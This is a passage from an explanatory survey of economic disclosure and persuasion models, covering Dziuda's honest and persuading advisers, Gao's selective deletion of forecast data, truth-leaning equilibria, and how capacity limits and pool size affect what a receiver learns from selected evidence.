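If the adviser has 20 Right arguments and 10 Left ones, the quality of Right is 2/3 and the client should choose it. But his belief after 20 Right arguments is only 0.46, so he chooses Left. Dziuda calls this a skeptic mistake. The client makes it with both honest advisers and persuaders. He would choose Right if the adviser could prove that she had no more arguments to show.

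If a persuader has 40 Right arguments and 50 Left ones, the quality of Right is 0.44 and the receiver should choose Left. She shows him all 40 Right arguments and at most about 20 Left ones, so he believes the quality of Right is 0.66 and chooses Right. If an honest adviser had the same arguments, she would have shown all 50 Left ones, and the receiver would have chosen Left.

So the client can reject a strong case because it rests on few arguments, or accept a weak one because it rests on many. He makes the first mistake about 5% of the time overall, and the second about 14% of the time when his adviser is a persuader. In total, he chooses wrongly about one time in eight.

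A client who doesn't know which way the adviser might be biased can still infer the possible direction from a long report, because only honest advisers and persuaders for Right show many Right arguments. But Dziuda finds that the client ignores short reports. In a related model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), where disclosure is costly, senders biased in either direction withhold middling evidence.

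### What honest senders change

When more advisers are honest, a persuader's report can be more one-sided and is more persuasive. The table is again for an adviser with 50 Right arguments.

| Share of advisers who are persuaders | Most Left arguments a persuader shows | Client's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 14 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 18 | 0.74 |
| 75% | 20 | 0.71 |
| Close to 100% | 22 | 0.69 |

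Dziuda concludes that a financial adviser with a stake in an investment few other advisers push will be unusually persuasive and will say little against it.

The client is still better off when more advisers are honest, because he is less likely to meet a persuader. With his threshold at 1/2, he chooses wrongly about 17% of the time when nearly all advisers are persuaders. When half are persuaders, he chooses wrongly about 20% of the time after meeting a persuader, but only 5% of the time after meeting an honest adviser.

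Gao reads this result differently, writing that persuaders stop showing unfavorable evidence as the chance of an honest sender goes to zero. Dziuda's cap doesn't go to zero. In the example it rises to 22 Left arguments. What does disappear is the need to show any. Once there are no honest advisers at all, persuaders who hide every Left argument get the same belief of 0.693, and none of them can do better by showing one, because the client no longer has to treat it as a sign of honesty. (Large datasets can give senders other reasons to leave unfavorable observations in.)

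A small chance of honesty also helps to choose among equilibria in other disclosure games. Gao, following Hart and colleagues, assumes that each sender has a tiny chance of being someone who always shows everything, and that doing so brings a tiny reward. Economists use the term "truth-leaning" for an equilibrium that remains as both the chance and the reward shrink to zero. In such an equilibrium, a sender who gains nothing by hiding evidence shows everything. The receiver takes an unexpected report at face value, because only an honest sender would have sent it.

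This rules out the odd equilibrium in the used-car example in which sellers with one pass say nothing because they expect the buyer to assume they also have two fails. With a few honest sellers, some of those whose only report is a pass would show it. An honest seller who also had two fails would show those too, so the buyer would believe that a lone pass was the seller's only report and put the chance that the car is good at 2/3. The other sellers with one pass would then want to show theirs.

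The honest advisers in Dziuda's main model automatically show everything, regardless of how the client will interpret it. Dziuda finds that an adviser who chose her report to help the client would have no reason to do otherwise. Suppose such an adviser has 50 Right arguments and 30 Left ones. If she shows them all, the client's belief is exactly right. If she has 50 and 10, the true quality is 0.83 and the client's belief is 0.736, but no report she can make would raise that belief, so she may as well show everything.

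When Dziuda replaces the honest advisers with benevolent ones and adds a small penalty for hiding arguments, the same equilibrium is still the only one left. However, the proof keeps a small fraction of automatically honest advisers.

### Familiar problems and less informed experts

A client who knows roughly how many arguments to expect is much harder to mislead. If he knows only that there are at most 100 in total, then 50 Right arguments could come with anywhere from 0 to 50 Left ones. If he knows that the total is between 60 and 70, there must be between 10 and 20 Left ones, so the quality of Right must be between 0.71 and 0.83.

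Dziuda proves that this kind of familiarity always helps the client, at least when he knows which way the adviser might be biased and the number of arguments is unrelated to the quality of Right. As in the car example, the harm disappears as he becomes certain of the total number of arguments. An inexperienced client chooses badly more often even when his adviser is honest.

A less informed adviser can therefore be more useful. Suppose one adviser may know up to 100 arguments, another never knows more than 40, and each shows 18 Right arguments. The first could be hiding up to 82 Left arguments, so as few as 18% of the arguments she knows may be Right ones. The second can be hiding at most 22, so at least 45% of hers must be Right ones.

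The drawback is that a sample of the arguments may not be representative. Let q be the share of the adviser's own arguments that favor Right. Dziuda assumes that a client who saw all of them would expect the quality of Right to be

1/2 + (q − 1/2)(1 − (1 − α)β).

Here α is the adviser's coverage, where 1 is the best, and β is how much precision she loses through poor coverage. If 80% of her arguments favor Right, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the client should expect a quality of 0.74 instead of 0.8.

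Which adviser a client should consult depends on β. If β is zero, a client whose threshold is 1/2 always prefers the adviser with less coverage. For any two advisers, he prefers the less informed one as long as β is below a cutoff, which is higher when persuaders are more common. Dziuda suggests that β is low for an adviser who has come across all the arguments and remembers a fair selection, and high for one who stopped looking after finding a fixed number.

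Dziuda uses newspapers as an example. A newspaper with many reporters gathers an enormous number of arguments and can choose freely among them. Readers of a small paper that carries only the most important news have a better idea of how much to expect. The example works only if readers know how little the small paper's reporters have found. If they know only that the paper is short of space, then for all they know it gathered as much as the larger paper and left out more.

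### How far the assumptions matter

The model explains why a persuader concedes anything but not which faults she picks, because it gives all arguments equal weight. Real arguments differ in weight, and a persuader will naturally admit to the faults that matter least. If the client can judge the weight of an argument once he hears it, the total weight of the Left arguments could probably replace their number, and the persuader would still have to concede something of substance. If he can't judge it, she can meet the required number with trivial faults.

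The client also doesn't know in advance which arguments should exist. Dziuda notes that Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) showed how a decision maker can extract more information by committing to treat specific arguments differently. A client who knows that every investment has fees can do something similar by asking about them.

Treating arguments as continuous matters because it means that an honest adviser practically never has zero Left arguments, and that a persuader can show an amount so small that it barely weakens her case. Neither is true when arguments come in whole numbers and there are few of them. Suppose there can be at most six arguments and the adviser has three for Right, so that she has zero, one, two or three for Left. If persuaders with three Right arguments hide all their Left ones, the client's belief after a one-sided report is 0.77, partly because a quarter of the honest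 advisers with three Right arguments really have no Left ones. Showing a single Left argument would prove that the adviser was honest, but it would also lower the client's belief to 0.75. A persuader with three Right arguments therefore hides all her Left ones, just as under sanitization.

If there can be eight arguments and she has four for Right, the receiver's belief in Right is 0.76 when she shows no Left argument and 0.80 when she shows one, so she prefers to show one. The result therefore requires a pool large enough that one concession does little harm to her case.

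The evidence on real audiences only partly fits the model. Marketing research usually finds that two-sided messages are more effective than one-sided ones and make the sender seem more truthful. In the model, though, a persuader's two-sided report works no better than her one-sided one. Dziuda suggests that adding a few naive clients, who take reports at face value, would make the model match this finding. One-sided reports impress naive clients most, so for persuaders to send any two-sided reports in equilibrium, rational clients would have to find those more convincing. This is plausible, but Dziuda doesn't work out the extended model.

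Dziuda also cites experiments by Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949), in which two-sided messages worked better on people who initially disagreed with the speaker and one-sided messages worked better on people who already agreed. The model can't reproduce this result because its clients start out with no arguments of their own, but Dziuda conjectures that it would if clients knew a few. A client who already knew some Left arguments would expect an honest adviser to mention arguments of that kind and would become suspicious if she didn't, while a client who knew only Right arguments would expect her to have few Left arguments to mention.

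Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) found that people who had heard both sides were also less easily swayed by later arguments for the other side. Dziuda expects the same of a client whose adviser has already convinced him of her honesty. The model is worse at explaining why politicians and media outlets have moved toward one-sided messages. Dziuda thinks competition or information overload may be the cause, but the model includes neither.

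## What changes when the evidence is a large dataset?

A car seller with three reports can show just one passing report, and the buyer can't tell whether anything is missing. The developer of a weather-forecasting program with a thousand past forecasts can't show only the correct ones, because every program makes mistakes and a spotless record would plainly be incomplete. But she can delete forecasts until the rest look like the complete record of a better program. Gao works out how much she gains from this when the receiver doesn't know how many forecasts she started with.

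### Imitating a better program

In Gao's example, a program that predicts rain is equally likely to be good or bad, and the developer wants a customer to believe it is good. Each forecast has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Good program | Bad program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts dry weather, stays dry | 60% | 40% | 3/2 |
| Predicts rain, rains | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Predicts rain, stays dry | 10% | 30% | 1/3 |
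| Predicts dry weather, rains | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The good program is right 80% of the time and the bad one 60%.

Gao measures how much data the developer has by a number μ between 0 and 1, the developer's share of the largest dataset anyone could have. If the largest possible record is 1,000 forecasts, μ = 0.4 means the developer has 400. Chance matters little in records this long, and the model leaves it out. Whatever its length, a good program's record contains exactly 60% correct predictions of dry weather, 20% correct predictions of rain, and so on. A customer who took records at face value would be certain that a program was good if its record had these percentages.

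Suppose the program is bad and the developer has 900 forecasts. They include 360 correct predictions of dry weather, 180 correct predictions of rain, 270 false alarms and 90 missed rainy days. If she keeps 360, 120, 60 and 60 of these, respectively, she has 600 forecasts with exactly the percentages of a good program. She can't keep more than 600 at those percentages, because she has already used all her correct predictions of dry weather. She therefore needs one and a half times as much data as the developer of a good program who submits the same record.

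Gao calls this multiple the distinguishability factor. If outcome d has frequency f_H(d) under the better state and f_L(d) under the worse one, the factor is

r = max over d of f_H(d)/f_L(d).

(Gao's equation (4) says that the developer of a bad program submits ⅔μf_L. It should be ⅔μf_H, since the good program's distribution is the one she imitates.)

Every record the customer sees has the same percentages as a complete one, so he can't detect deletions by looking for odd patterns. Gao points out that the customer also needs some idea of how much data the developer should have.

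### How much data is enough

When the customer sees a record with the good program's percentages, he has to compare two groups: developers of good programs who hold exactly that much data, and developers of bad programs who hold one and a half times as much. If g is the density of μ, his posterior that the program is good is

g(μ) / [g(μ) + (3/2)g(3μ/2)].

The leading factor of 3/2 appears because deleting data compresses the bad programs' records into a narrower range. Developers with bad programs who hold between 300 and 330 forecasts all submit between 200 and 220.

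Gao's main example uses a triangular density, g(μ) = 2 − 4|μ − 1/2|, in which records of about 500 forecasts are most common and very short or very long ones are rare. For a record of 400 forecasts, g(0.4) and g(0.6) are both 1.6, so the posterior is 1.6/(1.6 + 2.4), or 0.4.

| Forecasts submitted | Forecasts the developer must hold if the program is bad | Belief that the program is good |
|---|---|---|
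| 200 | 300 | 4/13 (0.31) |
| 400 | 600 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 750 | 4/7 (0.57) |
| 600 | 900 | 8/11 (0.73) |
| 700 | 1,050 | 1 |

No developer has 1,050 forecasts, so a record of 700 proves that the program is good, as does any record longer than 667. A longer record never lowers belief that the program is good, so no developer gains by submitting fewer forecasts than she can.

The table also gives what Gao calls the burden of proof, the least data needed for a given belief. To bring the customer to a belief of 1/2, a developer must submit about 462 forecasts with the good program's percentages. If her program is bad, she needs 692 forecasts to select them from. A developer with 900 forecasts from a bad program therefore makes a better impression than one with 500 from a good program.

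Suppose customers differ in how sure they need to be, and one of them buys whenever he believes a program is at least 50% likely to be good. He buys 57% of the good programs that developers offer him and 19% of the bad ones. If he could see complete records, he would buy all the good ones and none of the bad ones.

### Which observations matter

Only the correct predictions of dry weather limit the developer of a bad program, since she has more than enough of everything else. The customer would learn just as much if developers could report only the number of those predictions. Gao notes that with two states the result is the same as under sanitization, with the most telling outcome as the only good news.

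More detailed records help the customer if they raise the distinguishability factor. Suppose the records also showed how confident each forecast was, and confident, correct predictions of dry weather made up 30% of a good program's forecasts and 10% of a bad one's. The factor would then be 3. A developer would need 334 forecasts instead of 667 to prove that her program was good, and 78% of the developers of good programs would have enough data, up from 22%.

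The customer also has to know what good and bad programs' records look like. Gao considers the possibility that the weather is easier to predict than the customer thinks, so that even a bad program correctly predicts dry weather in 45% of its forecasts. A record of 700 forecasts then no longer proves anything for certain, because the developer of a bad program could produce it from 933 forecasts. Asking the developer to test a standard program alongside her own wouldn't solve this, since she could delete some of those results too. Independent information about how well a standard program performs would help.

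### When a longer record is worse news

Suppose that half of all developers have records of around 250 forecasts and half have around 750, with none at exactly 500. (Gao's density for this case has two triangular peaks.) If developers of bad programs always submitted as much as they could, a record of 333 forecasts would prove that a program was good, because the developer of a bad one would have to start with 500, and none does. A record of 500 would prove that the program was bad, because only a developer who had deleted a third of her 750 forecasts could submit it.

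That can't be an equilibrium. A developer with a bad program and 750 forecasts would rather submit 333 than 500, so a record of 333 would no longer be evidence of a good program. In equilibrium, developers of bad programs submit fewer forecasts than they could, in a way that keeps the customer's belief at about 0.38 for every record between roughly 190 and 600 forecasts. A good program with 333 forecasts therefore gets no more credit than one with 500. Above that range, the belief climbs to 1 at 667 forecasts. Gao calls this levelling of beliefs "ironing".

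### Why mistakes can be worth showing

With three states, there may be no single outcome that counts as good news. Gao adds a medium program, which is right 65% of the time. Its forecasts are 40% correct predictions of dry weather, 25% correct predictions of rain, 30% false alarms and 5% missed rainy days.

The medium program misses rain only half as often as the good one. Its developer therefore needs twice as much data to imitate a good program, and she runs out of missed rainy days first. The developer of a bad program still needs only one and a half times as much.

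In the earlier example, the developer with a bad program and 900 forecasts submits 600 of them, including 60 missed rainy days. If she showed more than 60, her record could no longer be the complete record of a good program with 600 forecasts. If she showed only 45, the developer of a medium program with 900 forecasts could submit the same record. To submit a record with 60, the developer of a medium program would need 1,200 forecasts, more than anyone has. As long as the customer's estimate of quality is above medium, the possibility that the program is medium can only lower it. So the developer of the bad program does best to show some of these mistakes and delete others. Persuaders in Dziuda's model also disclose some unfavorable evidence, but only because some senders are honest, an assumption Gao's model does not need.

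A bad program can even look better than a medium one with the same amount of data. With close to 1,000 forecasts, the developer of a bad program can imitate a good program that has 667 forecasts, while the developer of a medium program can imitate a good program that has only 500.

More data can also make a developer less honest. If a medium program has few forecasts, developers of bad programs can imitate its record, so the customer doubts that record. If it has very many forecasts, its developer would rather imitate a good program. There may be a range in between where the developer of the medium program submits everything and the customer believes her.

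### Who gains and who loses

In the two-state example with the triangular density, every developer of a bad program gains from being able to delete data. The gain is the same for those with fewer than 500 forecasts, and above that it rises with the amount of data. Developers of good programs lose unless they have at least 667 forecasts, and only 22% of them do. On average, the customer's belief that the program is good is about 0.61 when it is good and 0.39 when it is bad. With complete records, these figures would be 1 and 0.

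All of this depends on the customer's uncertainty about μ. If he knows that every developer has between 500 and 700 forecasts, imitation fails completely. A developer with a bad program and 700 forecasts can produce at most 467 that look right, and the customer knows a complete record has at least 500. Imitation works only if the longest possible record is more than one and a half times as long as the shortest.

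Gao proves a more general result for any number of states. As the variance of μ goes to zero, so does the probability that the receiver's estimate differs noticeably from the truth. The paper's November 2023 version states the result for every possible dataset, which is too strong, because a developer who has a good program but an unusually short record still arouses suspicion, however rare such developers are. The January 2024 version makes the weaker claim about probability.

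### Why this equilibrium

The forecasting game has other equilibria, as disclosure games usually do. *Inference under Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), an early version of Gao's paper, finds three equilibria in a game where the sender has at most two observations. In two of them, a sender with a single favorable observation at least sometimes hides it, like the car sellers who say nothing because the buyer distrusts a single pass.

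Gao selects the truth-leaning equilibrium, in which senders hide evidence only when they gain by it. In the forecasting example, developers of good programs always submit their full records. The idea comes from *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017), which also proves that no equilibrium is better for the receiver. More surprisingly, he couldn't do better even by committing in advance to a response to every possible report.

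Their main example is a dean who wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. With probability 1/2, the professor has no evidence of his value and is worth 60 on average. With probability 1/4, he has good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90. With probability 1/4, he has bad evidence, such as a rejection, and is worth 30. In equilibrium, he shows good evidence and hides bad evidence. The dean pays 90 for good evidence and 50 for none, since 50 is the average value of professors who show nothing.

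If the dean could commit to a salary schedule before the professor speaks, he would have to pay at least as much for a rejection as for no evidence to get a professor to reveal a rejection. But a professor with a rejection is worth less than one with no evidence, so any difference in pay would give more to the professor who is worth less. The dean therefore does best by paying both the same, and the best common salary is 50, which is what he pays without commitment.

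The reasoning carries over to larger games. A sender can always pass for one with less evidence, but not for one with more. The receiver can therefore treat two such senders differently only by responding better to the one with more evidence, and he wants to do that only when the additional evidence is favorable. In that case she has good reason to show it anyway. Hart and colleagues find that the equilibria Dye and Shin studied also have truth-leaning outcomes. The stock market in those models therefore already separates good firms from bad as well as any pricing rule could.

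The result requires every sender to want the highest possible response, whatever her evidence, and to be able to show all of it. The receiver must choose from a continuous range, such as salaries. Whatever he believes, one response must be best for him, and others must get steadily worse the further they are from it. The comparison is only with rules that assign a definite response to each report, rather than a lottery over responses.

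Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. In equilibrium, a receiver does draw unfavorable inferences from silence, and the result implies that a receiver following the best possible policy would draw the same ones. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw such inferences. The argument fits a judge who sets the size of a penalty better than a jury that can only convict or acquit.

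Shaofei Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows what can go wrong when the receiver has only two options. An aircraft maker wants a regulator to approve a design that is equally likely to be good or bad. Tests of a bad design turn up failures with probability 2/3, and tests of a good one never do. The regulator approves only if it believes the design has at least a 2/3 chance of being good.

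If the maker always revealed failures, the regulator would infer from silence a 3/4 chance that the design was good and would approve it. The maker would then rather hide failures. If she always hid them, silence would leave the probability at 1/2 and the regulator would reject the design. Hiding would then gain her nothing, so a truth-leaning maker would reveal her failures. The game therefore has no truth-leaning equilibrium.

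Jiang considers two ways around the problem. The first gives the maker a tiny reward for honesty, and she then hides failures a quarter of the time. The second makes her slightly unsure how strict the regulator is, so silence always has some chance of success and she hides every failure. As the reward or the uncertainty shrinks to zero, so does the chance of approval, but how much she reveals still depends on which approach is used.

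### When the sender can only cut a record short

Gao's developer can delete any forecast, but the hedge-fund manager in Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* can only choose when her published record starts and has to show everything after that date.

Suppose, for example, that there are 26 funds, half of them good and half bad. Two have no trading record, six have one week of returns and 18 have two weeks. In any week, a good fund has a high return with probability 2/3 and a bad one with probability 1/3.

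| Full record, oldest week first | Good funds | Bad funds | Belief if investors saw everything | Belief in the truth-leaning equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Low, low | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Low, high | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| High, low | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High, high | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The order of the returns now matters, although it carries no information about quality. A manager can drop a low first week and show only the high second one, but she can't drop a low second week, so in that case investors see both weeks and judge her fund accurately. If managers could drop any week they liked, those with one high and one low week would all show only the high return, and investors' belief after seeing a single high return would be 6/11, or about 0.55. The restriction therefore also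 helps a manager whose only return is a high one, because fewer others can imitate her.

Some managers also show a low return they could have hidden. If everyone with only low returns showed nothing, investors' belief after an empty record would be 0.30. A manager with a single low return would then do better to show it, because investors would take it at face value and put the probability at 1/3. But if every such manager showed her low return and those with two still showed nothing, belief after an empty record would fall to 2/7, and managers with two low returns would want to show one. In equilibrium, a fifth of the managers with two low returns show one, and belief is 0.30 after either report.

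Jiang finds the same pattern in the full model. A manager sometimes starts her record earlier than seems wise and includes low returns that don't affect investors' belief. If two starting dates tie for the largest margin of high returns over low ones, she starts on the earlier one or before it, because fewer managers have records that long.

The full model sets no upper limit on how long a record can be. In Gao's example, 700 forecasts remove all doubt, because nobody could have the 1,050 needed to fake them. Jiang's investors can never rule out that a fund traded for longer than its record shows, so some doubt remains no matter how many weeks the manager discloses.

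## What if the sender can show only a few items?

In the earlier examples, the car sellers, investment advisers and software developers could all have shown everything they had, but many senders can't. A newspaper has a fixed number of columns, and many colleges limit how many recommendation letters an applicant may send. Farina and colleagues write K for a sender's capacity, the largest number of items she can show.

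A small K causes a different problem from an unknown N. The car seller whose only report was a pass had shown everything but couldn't prove it, because the buyer didn't know how many reports there were. If a receiver knows that a sender has ten items and can show only one, he doesn't hold the withholding of the other nine against her, because every sender has to do the same. But he can't tell how good those nine are.

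### Showing the best items

Milgrom's 1981 paper on unraveling also has an equilibrium for a sender who can show at most K items. She shows her K best, and the receiver assumes that the hidden items are no better than the worst one he sees. If she shows fewer than K, he treats each empty space as the worst possible item, so she has no reason to leave a space empty unless she has nothing better to put there.

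Farina and colleagues use "concealment" for leaving a space empty and "selection" for filling it with the best of a larger pool. When K equals N, a sender can only conceal. When N is much larger than K, she nearly always has enough good items to fill every space, so she selects and almost never conceals.

Other equilibria also exist. In the version that Farina and colleagues use, the sender also knows the state, which no item can prove. The receiver could therefore take any item, however favorable, as a sign that the state is low, and then nobody would show anything. Farina and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that better evidence always get a better response. (In their experiment, better evidence got a better response on average in 90% of comparisons.) They prove that every equilibrium meeting this requirement has the same outcome as the one in which senders show their K best items.

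### One letter from an urn

In the main example, an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, and the sender wants the receiver to think it is red. The sender draws N balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and each ball has a letter on it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

Suppose she can show one ball and the receiver knows N. She shows an A if she has one. The chance that N balls from a red urn include no A is 0.55ᴺ, and for a yellow urn it is 0.9ᴺ, so after an A the receiver's posterior that the urn is red is

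(1 − 0.55ᴺ) / [(1 − 0.55ᴺ) + (1 − 0.9ᴺ)].

The next table gives this posterior and the posteriors after the other letters for four values of N. Its last row shows informativeness, the correlation between the true state and the receiver's response. It is 0 if he learns nothing and 1 if he learns the state for certain.

| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a yellow urn yields an A | 10% | 34% | 65% | 99% |
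| Belief in red after an A | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Belief in red after a B | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Belief in red after a C | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Belief in red after a D | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Informativeness | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Any letter the sender shows is worse news when N is larger, but the receiver can still learn more from a larger pool. A B is weak evidence for a red urn if the sender has one ball, but almost proof of a yellow urn if she has ten, because ten balls from a red urn nearly always include an A. Farina and colleagues call this the revelation effect. It competes with the imitation effect, in which a sender with a yellow urn is more likely to find an A when she has more balls, and so to look like a sender with a red urn.

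In this example, the revelation effect is stronger up to N = 4. Beyond that, imitation is stronger, and by N = 50 nearly every sender shows an A whatever the color of her urn. Farina and colleagues prove that informativeness goes to zero as N grows with K fixed, provided the number of possible signals is finite and each signal can occur in every state.

### Three letters instead of one

When the sender can show at most three balls, informativeness is 0.70 when N is 3, 0.85 when N is 10 and 0.24 when N is 50. These differences come mostly from the sender's chance of having three As to show.

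| | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a red urn yields at least three As | 9% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance that a yellow urn yields at least three As | 0.1% | 7% | 89% |
| Belief in red after three As | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

When senders hold three balls, a report of three As is nearly conclusive but rare. When they hold ten, most senders with red urns can make that report and few with yellow urns can, so it separates the two groups well. When they hold 50, most senders with yellow urns can make it too.

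Raising K while N stays the same always helps a receiver who reasons correctly. Anyone who sees the three best balls also sees the best one, so he can't know less than before. The benefit is larger when N is 10, where informativeness rises from 0.45 to 0.85, than when N is 50, where it rises from 0.05 to 0.24. Informativeness also rises if N and K grow together, since the receiver then sees more of the evidence.

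### How much choice to allow

If a large pool can make a report nearly worthless, a receiver may want to limit what the sender can choose from. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) study a party who can verifiably disclose some, but not all, of its information. They find that rules limiting its discretion can make disclosures more informative and improve economic decisions. Farina and colleagues report that Fishman and Hagerty consider one disclosed item and two possible signals, and that even in this case informativeness need not consistently rise or fall as N changes.

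An intermediate amount of choice may be best, as in the example of the mechanics' reports. Suppose the seller has ten reports, the buyer knows this, and she can show him only one. The pass rates are still 2/3 for good cars and 1/3 for bad ones. If she can choose any of the ten, informativeness is only 0.09, because even a bad car gets at least one pass 98% of the time. Informativeness rises to 0.37 if a rule limits her choice to the two oldest reports, but falls back to 0.33 if she must show the oldest.

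Some choice helps here because a fail then means that both of the oldest reports were fails, which lowers the buyer's belief that the car is good to 1/5. A fail on a single compulsory report lowers it only to 1/3. But a pass chosen from two reports raises his belief to only 8/13, compared with 2/3 for a compulsory one. Letting the seller choose between two is therefore better for a buyer who rejects only cars that are very likely to be bad, while the compulsory report is better for a buyer who needs a belief of 0.65.

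The rule works only if the seller can't decide which reports count as the oldest. Someone has to choose the two candidate reports before she knows their results, or at least without her help.

### Scores instead of letters

The bleak result for large pools depends on the letters having a highest grade. With enough draws, senders with red urns and senders with yellow urns all find an A, and the receiver can't tell those A's apart. If the evidence is instead a score on a continuous scale, the best of many draws from a good urn can still be higher than the best of many draws from a bad one.

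In *Strategic sample selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask when the highest results from a larger pool are more informative than the same number of random ones. One of their examples is a teacher deciding whether to pick an exam question at random or let the student pick a favorite from a batch.

Suppose a student's ability is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the score on any question is ability plus luck. The teacher sees one score, knows how many questions the student could choose from, and guesses the student's ability. How often the teacher is wrong depends on how luck is distributed.

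| Distribution of luck | Wrong guesses, random question | Wrong guesses, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31% | 19% |
| Gumbel | 32% | 32% |
| Exponential | 18% | 31% |

Choosing the best of ten raises everyone's score. The teacher can correct for this by subtracting the average increase, but he can't remove the remaining scatter. Very high values are rare under a normal distribution, so the best of ten draws tends to fall in a narrow band, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared with 1 for a single draw. Under an exponential distribution, which has a thicker upper tail, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.24.

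The exact condition comes from comparing a single draw with the best of N. If a single draw has cumulative distribution F, the best of N has cumulative distribution Fᴺ, and

−log(−log Fᴺ) = −log(−log F) − log N.

On this transformed scale, choosing from N draws lowers the whole curve by log N. If the curve is a straight line, lowering it is the same as moving it sideways, so every score rises by the same amount and the teacher loses nothing. Only the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values such as floods, has this property. If the curve gets steeper as scores rise, as it does for the normal and logistic distributions, selection raises low scores more than high ones. This brings the scores closer together, which helps the teacher. If the curve flattens, as it does for the exponential, selection spreads the scores and hurts him.

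For some distributions, whether selection helps or hurts the receiver depends on how much convincing the receiver needs. Di Tillio and colleagues show in a 2017 presentation that when luck is uniformly distributed, selection helps a receiver who needs a lot of convincing and hurts one who is inclined to accept. With Laplace noise, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution on both sides, selection hurts the first receiver and helps the second.

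In the 2020 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that as N grows without limit, the teacher learns the student's ability exactly if luck is normally distributed. If luck is exponential, he never does, because theSdistribution of the best score settles into the Gumbel shape and his error rate levels off at about 32%. They also apply the mathematics to auctions, where the winning bids are the highest of a larger set, and find plausible conditions under which adding bidders makes the winning bids less informative about what the goods are worth.

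So the precision of the grading can matter as much as the amount of evidence. If the teacher saw only whether the chosen answer had earned an A, and any student could occasionally earn one, a long enough list of questions would make the grade useless. If he saw the exact score and luck were normally distributed, a longer list would make his judgment more accurate.

All of this assumes that the receiver allows for selection. In the 2018 version by Di Tillio and colleagues, a receiver who wrongly thinks a result is random does exactly as well with the best of two as with a random one, provided that luck is symmetric and he has no initial leaning either way. In the exam with normally distributed luck, a teacher who makes this mistake with the best of two wrongly passes 52% of the weak students instead of 31%, but wrongly fails 10% of the able ones instead of 31%. But with the best of ten, he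 would pass nearly everyone and be wrong 49% of the time, while a teacher who allowed for selection would be wrong 19% of the time.

### Senders who want only a little more

Selection can do damage even when the sender's bias isn't extreme. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) considers a sender who cares about the truth but wants the receiver to act somewhat differently from how he would choose to. She has many signals about the state, called anecdotes, and can pass on only one.

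If the sender and receiver wanted the same thing, she could pick a typical anecdote. If she wants a slightly higher response than he does, she picks one that is slightly too favorable. The receiver expects this and subtracts the usual slant, so she has to pick an even more favorable one. This continues until she reaches the outliers, where anecdotes are so far apart that the next one would raise his response more than she wants. In an earlier version, *Persuading with Anecdotes* (2021), Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that even a small difference in preferences can cause substantial losses for both sides when the receiver can't observe the sender's other anecdotes.

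A receiver can therefore reasonably prefer a poorly informed sender who shares his preferences to an expert who may not. Haghtalab and colleagues find this when anecdotes have thick tails, so that outliers are widely scattered and tell him little about what is typical. Thick upper tails are also what make a larger pool harmful in the exam example. (Dziuda's client can also do better with a less informed adviser, but there the reason is that she has less to hide.)

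### When the receiver doesn't know N either

Suppose the sender with the urn can show only one ball, and the receiver thinks she is equally likely to have drawn one, ten or 50. After an A, his posterior that the urn is red is 0.58. This is lower than 0.64, the average of the three posteriors he would have if he knew N. An A is the strongest evidence for red when the sender drew a single ball, but senders with many balls are more likely to have an A to show, so only 13% of the As he sees come from single-ball senders.

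Farina and colleagues extend their theory to a random N in an online appendix. Their main comparative statics still hold, but they show this only for two states, two possible signals and a capacity of one. In that setting, a good signal is always better news than a bad one, whatever the receiver believes about N, so the sender never has a reason to hide a good signal.

With four letters, this can fail. If every sender showed her best letter, the receiver's posterior would be 0.32 after a B but 0.42 after a C. About 94% of the Cs would come from senders with only one ball, for whom a C means little. But about 41% of the Bs would come from senders with ten balls and no A, who almost certainly have yellow urns. A sender whose best letter was a B would then rather show a C if she had one. (The same thing happens if N is 2 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.7, so it doesn't depend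 on some senders having no choice.)

Showing the best letter is therefore no longer an equilibrium. A sender with an A still shows it, but about a quarter of the senders who have both a B and a C but no A show the C. The receiver's belief is 0.36 after either a B or a C. Informativeness is 0.27, but it would be 0.38 if the receiver learned N each time before seeing the letter, so not knowing N reduces informativeness beyond what the limited capacity already does.

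Di Tillio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for continuous scores. In their 2017 presentation, they warn that some results may look "too good to be true" when the receiver doesn't know how much selection has taken place. In the 2018 version, they point out that a sender might then hold back her best result.

With a Gumbel distribution, a teacher who knows N is wrong 32% of the time whatever N is, so any additional error comes from not knowing N. If he knows only that students are equally likely to have had one question or ten, and all of them submit their best answer, he is wrong 38% of the time, because he doesn't know how much to subtract. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that any uncertainty about N hurts the receiver in the Gumbel case.

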